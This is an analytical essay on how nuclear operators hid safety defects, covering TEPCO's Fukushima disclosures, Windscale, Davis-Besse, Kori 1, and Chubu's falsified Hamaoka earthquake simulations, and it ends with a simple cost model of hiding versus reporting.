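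*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that NISA, like TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA had not told the public or kept records of its discussions with TEPCO. The commission accused TEPCO of using alternative studies and lobbying to delay action, and called the accident "manmade". NISA did little with the information it had, so it might not have acted on the 15.7-metre estimate in 2008 either. Earlier disclosure would have helped mainly if NISA had been willing to order changes or if outsiders had also seen the figure.

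The courts were more lenient with TEPCO's executives. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but citizens' review panels forced a criminal case against Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata. The three men were accused of negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mainly sick and elderly patients evacuated from a hospital. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019 for lack of evidence (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020, *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*). In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final and held that a tsunami of that size had been unforeseeable, Newsday reported. Katsumata had died by then.

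In July 2022 a civil court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, about $99 billion, ruling that better precautions could have prevented the disaster. The High Court rejected that reasoning in June 2025 and found that the executives could not have predicted the tsunami, according to TerraDaily.

The judges in these cases decided whether the executives were personally liable for failing to prevent the disaster, not whether TEPCO should have reported the estimate sooner. A regulator needs to hear about a possible danger long before there is enough evidence to convict anyone for ignoring it.

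### The instruction not to say "meltdown"

The fuel in three of the plant's reactors melted in the days after the earthquake. TEPCO first used the word "meltdown" in May 2011, after a computer simulation showed that almost all the fuel in one reactor had melted and fallen to the bottom of the containment. But the company's emergency manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent of the fuel, according to IEN's *Japan lawmaker denies pressuring TEPCO not to say meltdown*. If staff had followed the manual, they could have identified a meltdown within three days, Nuclear Engineering International reported. TEPCO revealed this only in February 2016.

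TEPCO then asked three lawyers to investigate. They reported on 16 June that Masataka Shimizu, TEPCO's president in 2011, had ordered staff not to use the word "meltdown". He had sent the instruction to Muto through a public relations official while Muto was giving a press conference. The lawyers thought Shimizu believed the prime minister's office wanted to approve any announcement of a meltdown, but they could not say who had told him this. Yukio Edano, a senior member of the government in 2011, called it "unthinkable" that officials had made such a request, according to *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown*.

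The lawyers found no breach of the law and thought it would be difficult to call the delay a "deliberate cover-up". But Naomi Hirose, by then TEPCO's president, told reporters on 21 June 2016, "I would say it was a coverup," according to the Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to ‘coverup’ during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016).

Hirose's description is more convincing, because Shimizu's order kept the public from hearing how serious the accident was, whether or not the idea came from the government. The National Diet of Japan's commission had already found that, after the accident, TEPCO released only confirmed facts and held back information it considered uncertain or inconvenient. Uncertainty is a poor excuse here, because the 5 percent threshold in the manual would have allowed TEPCO to announce a meltdown two months before it had the simulation results.

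## Concealment in Britain, the United States and South Korea

People also hid safety problems at Windscale in England in 1957, at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2001 and at Kori in South Korea in 2012. These cases involved neither the censorship that might explain the Soviet cases nor the unrealistic inspection standard that explains some of the Japanese ones.

| | Windscale | Davis-Besse | Kori 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
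| Hidden fact | An inquiry's full criticism of how the operator ran the plant | Earlier inspections had not covered the whole reactor lid | The reactor lost all power for 12 minutes |
| Decision-maker | The prime minister | Engineers acting for the company | The plant's manager |
| Motive | To protect a nuclear agreement with the United States, and public confidence | To avoid an early shutdown | Probably fear of the reaction, a year after Fukushima |
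| Time hidden | 30 years | From autumn 2001 to at least March 2002 | Just over a month |
| Penalty | None | $28 million for the company; probation for two employees | Manager sacked; head of the company resigned |

### The Windscale fire, 1957

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's atomic bombs in two reactors known as piles. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, ran the site. Fans cooled each pile by blowing air through its graphite core and out of a chimney about 120 metres tall.

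Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, and the graphite stores energy that can later escape in a burst of heat. To release this energy gradually, Windscale's staff occasionally warmed the graphite core with a short chain reaction. On 8 October 1957, during the eighth such operation, they heated the core a second time while parts of it were still getting hotter. At least one can of uranium fuel probably burst, and the uranium caught fire in the cooling air.

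When staff looked inside on 10 October, about 120 fuel channels seemed to be burning. The next day they turned off the fans and put the fire out with water. Filters at the top of the chimney caught much of the radioactive dust, but iodine-131 escaped and contaminated pasture. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Authority arranged a ban on milk from 17 farms. The ban soon covered a much wider area.

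The British public knew about the Windscale fire within days, whereas the Soviet government said nothing about the explosion at Mayak less than two weeks earlier. But the British government hid the full report of its inquiry into the fire.

Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry, was himself one of three men who managed Britain's nuclear programme, and the weapons group he ran used Windscale's plutonium. According to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, a reprint of his findings, his committee sat at the plant from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits. The committee reported to the Authority's chairman on 26 October.

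The committee concluded that the second heating had caused the fire because staff applied it too soon and too quickly. It praised how they fought the fire but strongly criticised technical and organisational failings at the plant. David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist who later studied the accident, found that the person in charge of this difficult operation had no formal written guidance beyond a memo of fewer than 100 words.

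### Why Macmillan withheld the Penney report

On 8 November Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told the House of Commons that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. He published a White Paper, a government document for Parliament, with a less technical version of the report by Penney's committee. In an introduction, Macmillan blamed the accident partly on poor instruments and partly on errors of judgement by unnamed staff.

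Macmillan had told the Cabinet that publishing the original report would not be in the public interest. *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, published in the Los Angeles Times when the papers came out, reported that officials then tried hard to recover every copy. Macmillan withheld the report even from Sir Christopher Hinton, who now headed the electricity industry and was responsible for its future nuclear power stations. The Soviet Ministry of Power was in a similar position after the Leningrad accident, although Hinton's reactors were of a different type from the one that had burned.

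Macmillan's main concern was the United States, which had ended its wartime atomic partnership with Britain in 1946. He was about to restore the partnership when the pile caught fire. In *No stranger to fall-out*, Barnaby (1998) interviewed Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, who had found Macmillan's copy of the report with notes in red on every page. Arnold said Macmillan feared that the accident would help Americans who still opposed cooperation. Sun, an engineer at the company that now runs the site, describes a private note in which Macmillan worried that Congress might not consent if the report was published.

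But Macmillan's government did share information from the report with an American atomic energy team. This makes sense if Macmillan worried less about what American specialists knew than about what American politicians might read in a newspaper. The two countries signed their agreement on nuclear weapons in 1958.

He also had a domestic reason. Nuclear Engineering International reports that he thought the criticism was severe enough to shake the British public's confidence in nuclear power. In 1988 the Authority's secretary, Mark Baker, said that this concern had mattered less than the American reaction. Baker may have been right, but his explanation was also the less embarrassing one for a public body.

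There are two conflicting accounts of the Authority's role. In one, it wanted the government to publish the whole report. In the other, Macmillan ordered a new version after members of the Authority told him they were concerned about the findings. Both could be true, since the members may have disagreed.

### How much the British public did not know

The Cabinet papers show clearly that Macmillan withheld the report on purpose, but whether its contents mattered is disputed. In January 1988 the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told MPs that the newly released papers contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects. He pointed out that the government had produced four White Papers within a year of the fire, and that some 70 reports had appeared in all (Hansard, 1988).

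Parkinson was partly right. The White Paper summarised the cause accurately, and Macmillan told Parliament in 1957 that the Authority had organisational deficiencies, which he had asked the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck to help correct. But without the details, readers could not weigh the staff's mistake against the Authority's failings. Newspapers speculated about who was to blame and named at least one person who had been away throughout the fire.

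Arnold called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and thought the government had blamed the staff unfairly. She told Barnaby that a well-known man, whom she would not name, had pressed her to leave this argument out of her book. Publishing Penney's report would have shown how badly the Authority had prepared the staff, though it would not have cleared them, because he too gave the second heating as the primary cause.

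Other accusations about Windscale are weaker. The Christian Science Monitor's *Recklessness and deceit in Britain's nuclear industry* reported that the government concealed the release of polonium, a highly toxic radioactive element, until 1983 because mentioning it would have revealed a bomb secret. But a minister's written answer in Hansard (1988) lists two 1958 papers, one in *Nature*, in which Authority employees referred to polonium. The release was therefore not a complete secret, though health officials may not have been told what it meant for the public.

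Lord Hatch, a member of the House of Lords, made a more serious claim (Hansard, 1989). He said that the Macmillan papers described an earlier accident in 1957 that contaminated more than 800 dairy farms, and that the government had concealed it.

The full Penney report became public in January 1988 under the normal 30-year rule for releasing government papers, and nobody suffered a penalty for the secrecy. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, said in an answer recorded in Hansard under the title *windscale fire* that the government was still withholding a limited number of documents.

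In 1957 the MP Harold Davies asked Macmillan for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that this would be difficult, because all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in one way or another. The government later created the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to license and regulate nuclear plants, partly in response to the Windscale fire. One of its first recruits was Ronald Gausden, who had managed the Windscale piles at the time of the fire and became chief inspector in 1976.

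### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on the shore of Lake Erie in Ohio, has a pressurized water reactor. A pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch keeps the reactor's cooling water liquid at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit. Operators add boric acid to this water to absorb neutrons and so adjust the reactor's power. The control rods pass through 69 nozzles in the head, the domed steel lid of the reactor vessel.

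In the 1990s nozzles at some reactors of this type began to crack where they were welded to the head. Engineers feared that a broken nozzle could shoot out and leave a hole through which the cooling water would escape. A small leak could also be dangerous, but over a longer time. The dilute acid in the water does little damage inside the vessel, which has a thin lining of stainless steel. But water that leaks through a crack boils away and leaves the acid on the outside of the head, where it can become strong enough to eat into the ordinary steel.

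In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of these reactors how likely their nozzles were to crack and what they had done to check. An operator that did not plan to inspect its reactor head by 31 December had to show why it was safe to wait. The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, had already planned a shutdown for early 2002 and did not want an earlier one. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough to justify running the reactor until then. The NRC eventually let the reactor run until 15 February 2002.

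The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) describes what prosecutors said was false in these letters, which concerned inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000. The company's engineers had written that they could inspect parts of the head that they could not, and that they had completed procedures for controlling boric acid corrosion when they had not. The NRC also received photographs of the head with captions that wrongly suggested conditions had generally been good for a visual inspection.

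During the planned shutdown, in March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the head. Acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through about 15 cm of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about a centimetre thick, still held back the water, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure alone.

When the company wrote to the NRC, it hid the fact that its inspections could not have ruled out a cavity. The NRC needed this information because it was deciding whether to rely on those inspections for another six weeks. There is no sign that the company knew about the cavity at the time.

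### What the company admitted and what it paid

In January 2006 the company signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges as long as a company meets agreed conditions. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had "knowingly made false representations" to the NRC on its behalf. A design engineer, Prasoon Goyal, made a similar agreement. A grand jury indicted two other former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a former contractor, Rodney Cook.

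The prosecutions of individuals were less clear-cut than the company's admission. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) called Siemaszko the "whistleblower", even though prosecutors accused him of helping to deceive the regulator. Juries later acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen and Siemaszko on some charges, for which both received probation. Even so, Davis-Besse offers the strongest proof of intent among these three cases, because the company accepted responsibility and two juries heard the evidence.

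The company agreed to pay $28 million, then the largest penalty against a nuclear operator. More than $23 million was in fines, and the remaining $4.3 million went to community projects, including a wetland restoration and a hiking trail. A senior Justice Department official said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection, which supports the view that the company's motive was money.

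The NRC had already fined FirstEnergy, the parent company, $5.45 million for failing to stop the leak. NBC News' *Nuclear plant owner fined $28 million* reported that Davis-Besse's two-year closure cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. The $5.45 million and $28 million fines together came to less than 6 percent of the cost of the closure.

However, the company would have lost most of the $600 million even if it had not misled the NRC. Acid takes years to make a hole that size, so an inspection in December 2001 would have found nearly the same damage and led to a similar closure. The company could have saved most of the money only by inspecting the head properly in the 1990s, when the corrosion was slight or had not begun. Misleading the NRC gained the company about six weeks of electricity sales, during which a thin lining was probably all that prevented a serious leak.

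### The power failure at Kori 1, 2012

Kori 1, near the port of Busan, was South Korea's oldest power reactor. In February 2012 its state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), had shut it down for a month of refuelling and maintenance. The fuel still needed cooling, and the cooling pumps ran on electricity.

On 9 February, two of the plant's three grid connections and one of its two main emergency diesel generators were under maintenance. During a test, a worker who was not following the procedure cut off the last grid connection. The second diesel generator should have started automatically, but did not because of a fault in its compressed-air starting system, according to Laka's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage*, an entry in a Dutch foundation's archive of nuclear incidents. World Nuclear News' *Power shortage prompts Kori 1 restart*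 adds that a third generator was available, but staff had to start it by hand.

For 12 minutes, no pumps moved water past the fuel in the reactor or in the storage pool for used fuel, before staff reconnected the plant to the grid. Takano, writing for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, reports that the reactor's cooling water warmed from 36.9°C to 58.3°C. At that rate it would have reached 100°C in about 23 more minutes. Boiling water can still cool fuel as long as the fuel stays covered, so the reactor was not minutes from a meltdown. But if the power had stayed off, staff would have had to find another way to keep the fuel covered.

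The reactor's manager decided to conceal the failure, although he was legally required to notify the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, the South Korean regulator. The rules allowed him 15 minutes to do so, according to Tradebomber's blog post *South Korea* (2012). Nakano's *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch* cites people close to the case who said that plant officials had covered up the failure systematically, which suggests that he did not act alone.

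The manager's motive has to be inferred from the circumstances. Eleven months earlier, a total loss of power had led to the meltdowns at Fukushima, and now an ageing plant beside one of the country's largest cities had briefly lost all power too. The cause was also embarrassing, because one of the plant's own workers had cut the power and the backup supply had failed.

The regulator learned of the power cut at Kori 1 only because a member of Busan's city council overheard engineers from the plant talking in a restaurant, Tradebomber reports. By then more than a month had passed, and KHNP had restarted the reactor before anyone outside the plant could ask why an emergency generator had failed. Emirates 24/7's *Power cut at reactor in S Korea stirs criticism* (2012) reported that the regulator then ordered KHNP to shut the reactor down for an inspection.

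In findings published on 21 March, the regulator concluded that the manager had known about the event and chosen not to report it, so there was little dispute about intent. By then KHNP had dismissed the manager and was itself facing prosecution, according to World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1* (2012). The head of KHNP offered to resign in April, World Nuclear News' *Kim resigns over Kori* reported.

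KHNP also asked for outside help, and the IAEA sent its own staff and experts from four European countries to review safety at the plant from 4 to 11 June (IAEA, 2012). The government later restarted the reactor during a power shortage. World Nuclear News reported an official argument that the reactor had always been safe and that the problem was "how safe people felt". This described the problem poorly, because an emergency generator had failed when the reactor needed it and the plant's manager had kept the failure from the regulator.

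### Secrecy under different governments

Of the three cases, Windscale is the weakest test of whether concealment depends on the political system, because it was a weapons plant like Mayak. Arnold thought that the discovery of Soviet spies in the British programme had made officials afraid to release any information, and that secrecy then became a habit the industry found hard to break. A democratic government could therefore hide information about a reactor accident for some of the same reasons as the Soviet government.

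Weapons secrecy played no part in the concealment at Davis-Besse or Kori. Both plants generated electricity for civilian customers, in countries with elections, independent courts and a free press, and the NRC had inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse. The engineers and the manager still misled the regulator. Much like TEPCO's maintenance staff, they were close to the work and had a schedule or a reputation to protect.

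The political system made a larger difference to what happened next. The American prosecutors and the South Korean regulator published their findings and named the company responsible, whereas Soviet officials kept the Leningrad findings even from other operators. But prosecutors and journalists can only pursue cases they know about. The problem with the inspections at Davis-Besse came to light through a hole in the reactor head, and the blackout at Kori through a conversation overheard at a meal. Other cases may well have stayed hidden because they left no visible damage and nobody overheard them being discussed.

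## The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The concealment at Japan's Hamaoka plant took place in computer simulations, so it left no visible damage. Hamaoka is Chubu Electric Power's only nuclear plant and stands on the Pacific coast about 200 km west of Tokyo. NEI Magazine reports that it sits directly above a zone where two tectonic plates meet and where a very large earthquake is expected.

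All of Hamaoka's reactors have been idle since 2011, when the government asked Chubu to shut them down after the Fukushima accident. Chubu built a 22-metre sea wall and applied to restart unit 4 in 2014 and unit 3 in 2015. Before restarting them, it had to show the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA in 2012, that the reactors could withstand a severe earthquake. Chubu told the NRA that it selected its simulated earthquakes by a neutral rule, but its staff were picking ones that suited the company.

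### How engineers set a reference ground motion

The reference ground motion is the strongest shaking that an operator must show its plant can withstand. Engineers give its peak in gal, a unit of acceleration equal to one centimetre per second squared. Gravity is about 980 gal. A lower reference ground motion can reduce the cost of strengthening a plant and shorten construction, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

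The peak alone doesn't show how strongly a structure will react, because each pipe or building sways at its own natural frequency and responds most to shaking that matches it. Engineers therefore also draw a response spectrum, a curve that shows how strongly structures with different natural frequencies would react to the same earthquake.

Chubu Electric Power told the regulator that it based its reference ground motion on three kinds of calculation. The first applied a formula, based on records of past earthquakes, to the size and distance of each expected earthquake. The second simulated the rupture of a particular fault. The third covered earthquakes whose source nobody can identify in advance. The falsified data came from the fault simulations.

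These simulations build a large earthquake from many small ones spread across the fault. Nobody can predict exactly how a fault will break, so the program fills in the details with random numbers. Each set of random numbers produces a different wave (a record of how the ground would move) for the same earthquake.

At a review meeting in January 2019, Chubu explained that it dealt with this randomness by generating 20 waves, averaging their response spectra, and choosing the wave whose spectrum was closest to the average across north–south, east–west and vertical motion. Chubu called this the representative wave. It repeated the procedure for different faults and for more severe assumptions about them, and presented 225 representative waves in all.

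Even when followed honestly, the rule has a weakness, since many of the 20 waves will be stronger than the one closest to their average. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, considers the rule only a rough test of a plant's strength. But if an operator generates only one set of 20, the rule stops it from choosing whichever wave it likes.

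### The two ways Chubu defeated the rule

Chubu described both methods in *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), the report it gave the NRA and the industry ministry on 31 March 2026.

In the first method, staff typically had 100 sets of 20 waves generated. Each set had its own representative wave, and staff chose the set with the representative wave they wanted. The NRA saw only that set. Chubu was using this method by about 2012.

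The second method began in 2018, after the NRA made the review stricter. That May, the NRA told Chubu to include an earthquake on a fault close to the plant, known as A-17, and to assume that earthquakes in the area could start nearer the surface than 8 km. Chubu agreed in August to assume 5 km. Its staff then worked as follows:

1. They looked through the representative waves of, for example, 100 sets and found none that was suitable.
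2. They put all 2,000 individual waves into a spreadsheet and extracted those that stayed within the design spectrum, a limit Chubu had already derived from its earthquake formula.
3. They plotted these waves and chose one.
4. They picked 19 others from the 2,000 so that the chosen wave would be the closest to the average of the 20.

Staff later used this method for earthquakes in which several faults break together. They expected these to produce very strong shaking, so they did not look for a suitable set first. They accepted waves that slightly exceeded the design spectrum, for example by up to 10 percent, and checked their choice with the engineers responsible for making the plant's equipment and buildings earthquake-resistant. A neutral selection would not have required their opinion.

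### An invented example of the bias

The following numbers are invented and do not come from Hamaoka. They include only each wave's peak, whereas Chubu had to compare whole spectra in three directions.

Suppose a simulated earthquake produces waves whose peaks average 1,000 gal, with a standard deviation of 150 gal, so about two-thirds peak between 850 and 1,150 gal. An operator that follows the rule generates 20 waves and reports one that peaks at about 1,000 gal.

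The average of 20 waves varies much less than a single wave, with a standard deviation of 150/√20, or about 34 gal. If the operator generates 100 sets, the lowest average will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below 1,000 gal, at roughly 915 gal. The operator can then report a wave of about that strength that really is the closest to its set's average.

An operator that chooses the wave first can get a much lower figure. Among the 2,000 waves in those 100 sets, about 45 will peak below 700 gal. The operator can take a wave that peaks at 700 gal, add nine slightly weaker waves and ten slightly stronger ones, and present a set that averages about 700.

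| Procedure | What the operator does | Peak it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Generates one set of 20 waves | About 1,000 gal |
| First method | Generates 100 sets and picks the one with the lowest average | About 915 gal |
| Second method | Picks one wave out of 2,000, then 19 others around it | 700 gal |

The example also suggests why Chubu's staff turned to the second method in 2018. Generating more sets lowers the result only a little, and the new assumptions about the A-17 fault required a larger reduction.

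### Why selected data are hard to catch

The figures in a falsified set were genuine, but Chubu lied about how it had assembled the 20 waves. To discover this, an inspector would have to know how many waves Chubu had generated and what had happened to those it left out. The same is true of any result picked from many attempts, including the test results that AI developers publish.

While inspectors could check TEPCO's crack records against the equipment itself, they had no physical object to compare with Chubu's simulations. The main evidence was in the simulation contractor's reports, some of which noted that waves had been swapped. But these reports left out the results for the waves that Chubu had rejected, so readers could not reconstruct every choice.

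### From the NRA's approval to a public admission

In September 2023, after a review of about nine years, the NRA broadly approved a reference ground motion with a peak of 1,200 gal. Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the data behind Chubu's figures and how Chubu produced them. The criticism is fair, because the NRA had asked for the stricter assumptions and had reason to look closely at how Chubu met them.

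In February 2025 the NRA received an outside tip that Chubu might have used different data from those it had described. The tip came through a legal channel for reporting violations of reactor law, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric’s Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies but kept this case quiet, partly to protect the informant.

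The NRA contacted Chubu on 15 May 2025 and held a first meeting six days later. Chubu's staff then told their president, Kingo Hayashi, that they could answer the NRA's questions on technical grounds, and mentioned no suspicion of wrongdoing. Further meetings followed in July and September. At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked to see the original contractor's reports and Chubu's written instructions to the contractor.

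Within a month, Chubu could no longer defend its account. On 25 and 26 November, the department that handled earthquake data told the company's compliance division that the reports revealed the first method and that it could not give the NRA a reasonable explanation. The department reported the second method on 1 December. Hayashi learned of both methods the next day, and Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December.

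Chubu made the case public on 5 January 2026, when Hayashi said the company might have underestimated the shaking at the plant, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric May Have Underestimated N-Plant Quake Risks* (2026). The NRA had already stopped its review. The Star's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* (2026) reported on 14 January that the NRA would also order Chubu to submit a detailed account.

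### How the number of affected cases grew

In its March report, Chubu could document the first method in 105 of the 225 cases and the second in three. Staff told investigators that they had used the second method in about 80 cases, but the contractor's reports did not confirm most of these. In 77 cases, Chubu could not tell from those reports which method staff had used, if either. In the remaining 40, staff had reused the random numbers from a related simulation, so any bias in that earlier choice could have carried over.

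On 1 July 2026 the NRA's staff published the results of their own inspection at Hamaoka. They found that Chubu had asked its contractor to pick favourable waves from more than 1,000, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. They also found that Chubu had kept almost no records of how it set the reference ground motion, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

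The inspectors also reported that Chubu had collected or rewritten data in 69 of the 225 data sets after the NRA began its questioning in May 2025. Those 69 sets relate only to the suspected attempt to hide the falsification, and the original falsification was much wider. "We suspect there was a cover-up," said the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka. The NRA did not ask for the contractor's original reports until more than five months after it first contacted Chubu, so the staff under suspicion had time to prepare their evidence.

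Chubu had also set up a committee of outside lawyers, which submitted its report on 11 September, and Chubu published it three days later. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reported that the committee confirmed improper practice, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026), adds that the committee could not judge the remaining 17 because too little documentation survived.

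### Pressure to restart and warnings that managers dismissed

The lawyers' committee found that staff felt pressured by senior management over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team working on the application. The committee did not directly link Hayashi or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation.

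Delays in the NRA's review cannot explain how the practice began, because staff were already using the first method about two years before Chubu applied. Pressure from those delays better explains why they continued, and why they adopted a more blatant method when the NRA tightened its demands. They also had earlier false statements to protect, since a correction in 2019 would have exposed results that Chubu had been submitting since 2014.

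Some staff seem to have convinced themselves they were doing nothing wrong. The committee described a home-made "theory of justification", a phrase used in the headline of CBC News' *「独自の正当化理論が存在していた」* (2026). Yoitabi News' *中部電力、浜岡不正「経営責任」で会長・社長退任* (2026) reports that many people inside Chubu firmly believed their method of assessing earthquakes was correct, so an internal complaint changed nothing. Confidence in the result might explain why staff did not think they were endangering the plant, but it doesn't explain why they described a different method to the NRA.

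In August 2018 another employee in the department pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not state how staff chose the representative wave. Colleagues later questioned the second method and said repeatedly that the documents should describe what staff were really doing. Chubu did not change the documents. Whistleblowers reported possible falsification in 2019 and 2021, and World Nuclear News reports that senior management dismissed their concerns both times.

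Chubu had internal checks that could have caught the problem. In June 2018, after the NRA complained that Chubu's documents repeatedly lacked evidence, the company appointed an expert from outside the earthquake team to review them. But no rule required the manager who approved a document to check that anyone had acted on the expert's comments. The earthquake team gave its contractor detailed instructions at meetings and by e-mail, without a written specification. A small group reviewed the choice of waves but did not record its reasons. Quality assurance staff did not object to the lack of a written plan for the work.

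Wakasugi's *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (2026), a software engineer's blog post on the committee's report, notes that the committee found neither the outside expert nor the internal helpline had worked. The committee also blamed the subject's specialised nature, which weakened control by people outside the team, and managers' poor understanding of the NRA's review.

### How much the hazard was understated

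Nobody has published a calculation of how strong the shaking would have been if Chubu had followed its own rule. Chubu wrote in March that it could not yet tell how the falsification had affected the results.

The approved peak of 1,200 gal may not be false, since Kamisawa traces it to the earthquake formula, which was not part of the falsification. The simulations mattered because one run without manipulation might have exceeded the design spectrum and forced Chubu to plan for stronger shaking. The strongest simulated earthquake on the A-17 fault alone had a horizontal peak of 1,115 gal, a little below the limit. Kamisawa guesses that staff manipulated the data to avoid going far above 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 gal vertically. Chubu's description of the second method strongly supports this guess, since staff selected waves for staying within or close to the design spectrum.

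Chubu's report also suggests that the excess for A-17 was not limited to an occasional wave. Staff turned to the second method when they could not find a suitable representative wave among many sets of 20, which implies that typical waves were stronger than they wanted. But the report does not give the size of the excess or the frequencies of shaking at which it occurred. Without these details, engineers cannot tell which parts of the plant would have needed strengthening.

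No reactor ran based on the falsified data, because units 3 and 4 never restarted. The answer still matters to people living nearby and to any future application. On 24 November 2026, Kotaro Tatsumi, an opposition member of parliament, asked the NRA to check with its own analysis, but the NRA declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

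It is also uncertain whether Chubu manipulated other calculations. By March the company had examined about 44,000 pages of documents submitted for unit 4 and 78,000 pages of supporting evidence, and had found no similar case outside the earthquake data. But the search was incomplete, and the groups that wrote the documents did much of it themselves. Chubu acknowledged that it could not detect misconduct that left no trace in the technical papers.

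### The consequences for Chubu

Chubu published the lawyers' report on 14 September 2026 and announced the same day that it would withdraw its applications to restart units 3 and 4. Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforming itself. He and Katsuno resigned effective 30 September to take responsibility, but Yoitabi News reported that both would stay on as special advisers from 1 October. Minoru Yasui became president.

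*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026), a Jiji Press article of 29 October, reports that Chubu expected a special loss of about 380 billion yen for the year ending in March 2027, partly because the withdrawal had made the plant's future uncertain and reduced the value of its assets. The company had forecast an annual profit of 160 billion yen but now expected a net loss of 21.5 billion, the largest in its history. Yasui stressed that the write-down did not mean Chubu would dismantle the plant.

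The next day, the industry ministry decided that it needed to order Chubu to improve its operations, and gave the company until 12 November to respond, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産省、中部電力に業務改善命令へ 浜岡原発の地震動評価の不正で弁明の機会 期限は11月12日* (2026). The eventual order also covered two other cases. Chubu had admitted in August that it had improperly billed costs for dismantling Hamaoka's two oldest reactors, and that workers had altered records of the equipment they removed, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Finds Improper Billing in N-Reactor Decommissioning* reported.

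On 26 November Chubu submitted its improvement plan and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that it asked Katsuno, who was president during the misconduct, to return the equivalent of three months' pay. A former head of the nuclear civil engineering department is to return a year's salary. Chubu did not penalise Hayashi, because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved. The plan contains 36 measures, and an outside committee will check whether Chubu carries them out, according to 日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026).

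## Why operators who wanted safe plants hid defects

None of the people who hid defects in these cases seems to have wanted an accident. Chubu's staff had nothing to gain from an earthquake that damaged their reactors, and TEPCO's maintenance crews worked beside the equipment whose cracks they left out of the records. But they also feared other outcomes, which usually seemed more likely than an accident.

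### A simple model of the choice

Suppose an operator finds a defect and can either report it or hide it. Reporting costs C, which covers the outage, the repair and the loss of standing with the regulator and the public. If the operator hides the defect, there is a probability p that somebody exposes it. The operator then pays C anyway, plus an extra penalty F for having hidden it. Hiding the defect also adds a small probability, q, of an accident. The accident would cost L in total, and the decision-maker would bear a share s of that. The expected costs are:

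- reporting: C
- hiding: p(C + F) + qsL

The operator's interest in safety appears only in the last term, qsL. The other terms would be the same for a defect that could never hurt anyone.

Some invented figures show how small that term can be. Let C be $100 million, F $200 million, p 0.1, q 1 in 10,000, L $100 billion and s 0.1. This value of L is close to the damages of about $99 billion that a Japanese court ordered TEPCO's former executives to pay in 2022. The expected cost of hiding is then $31 million, of which $30 million comes from the risk of exposure and $1 million from the risk of an accident. Reporting costs $100 million, so hiding is cheaper.

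Even if the decision-maker bears the whole cost of an accident (s = 1), the accident term rises to $10 million and hiding costs $40 million, still far less than $100 million.

| Situation | p | q | s | Cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | $31 million | Hide |
| Decision-maker bears the full cost | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $40 million | Hide |
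| Full cost, and exposure is likelier | 0.35 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $115 million | Report |
| Full cost, and the defect is more dangerous | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $130 million | Report |
| More dangerous defect, but only a tenth of the cost | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | $40 million | Hide |

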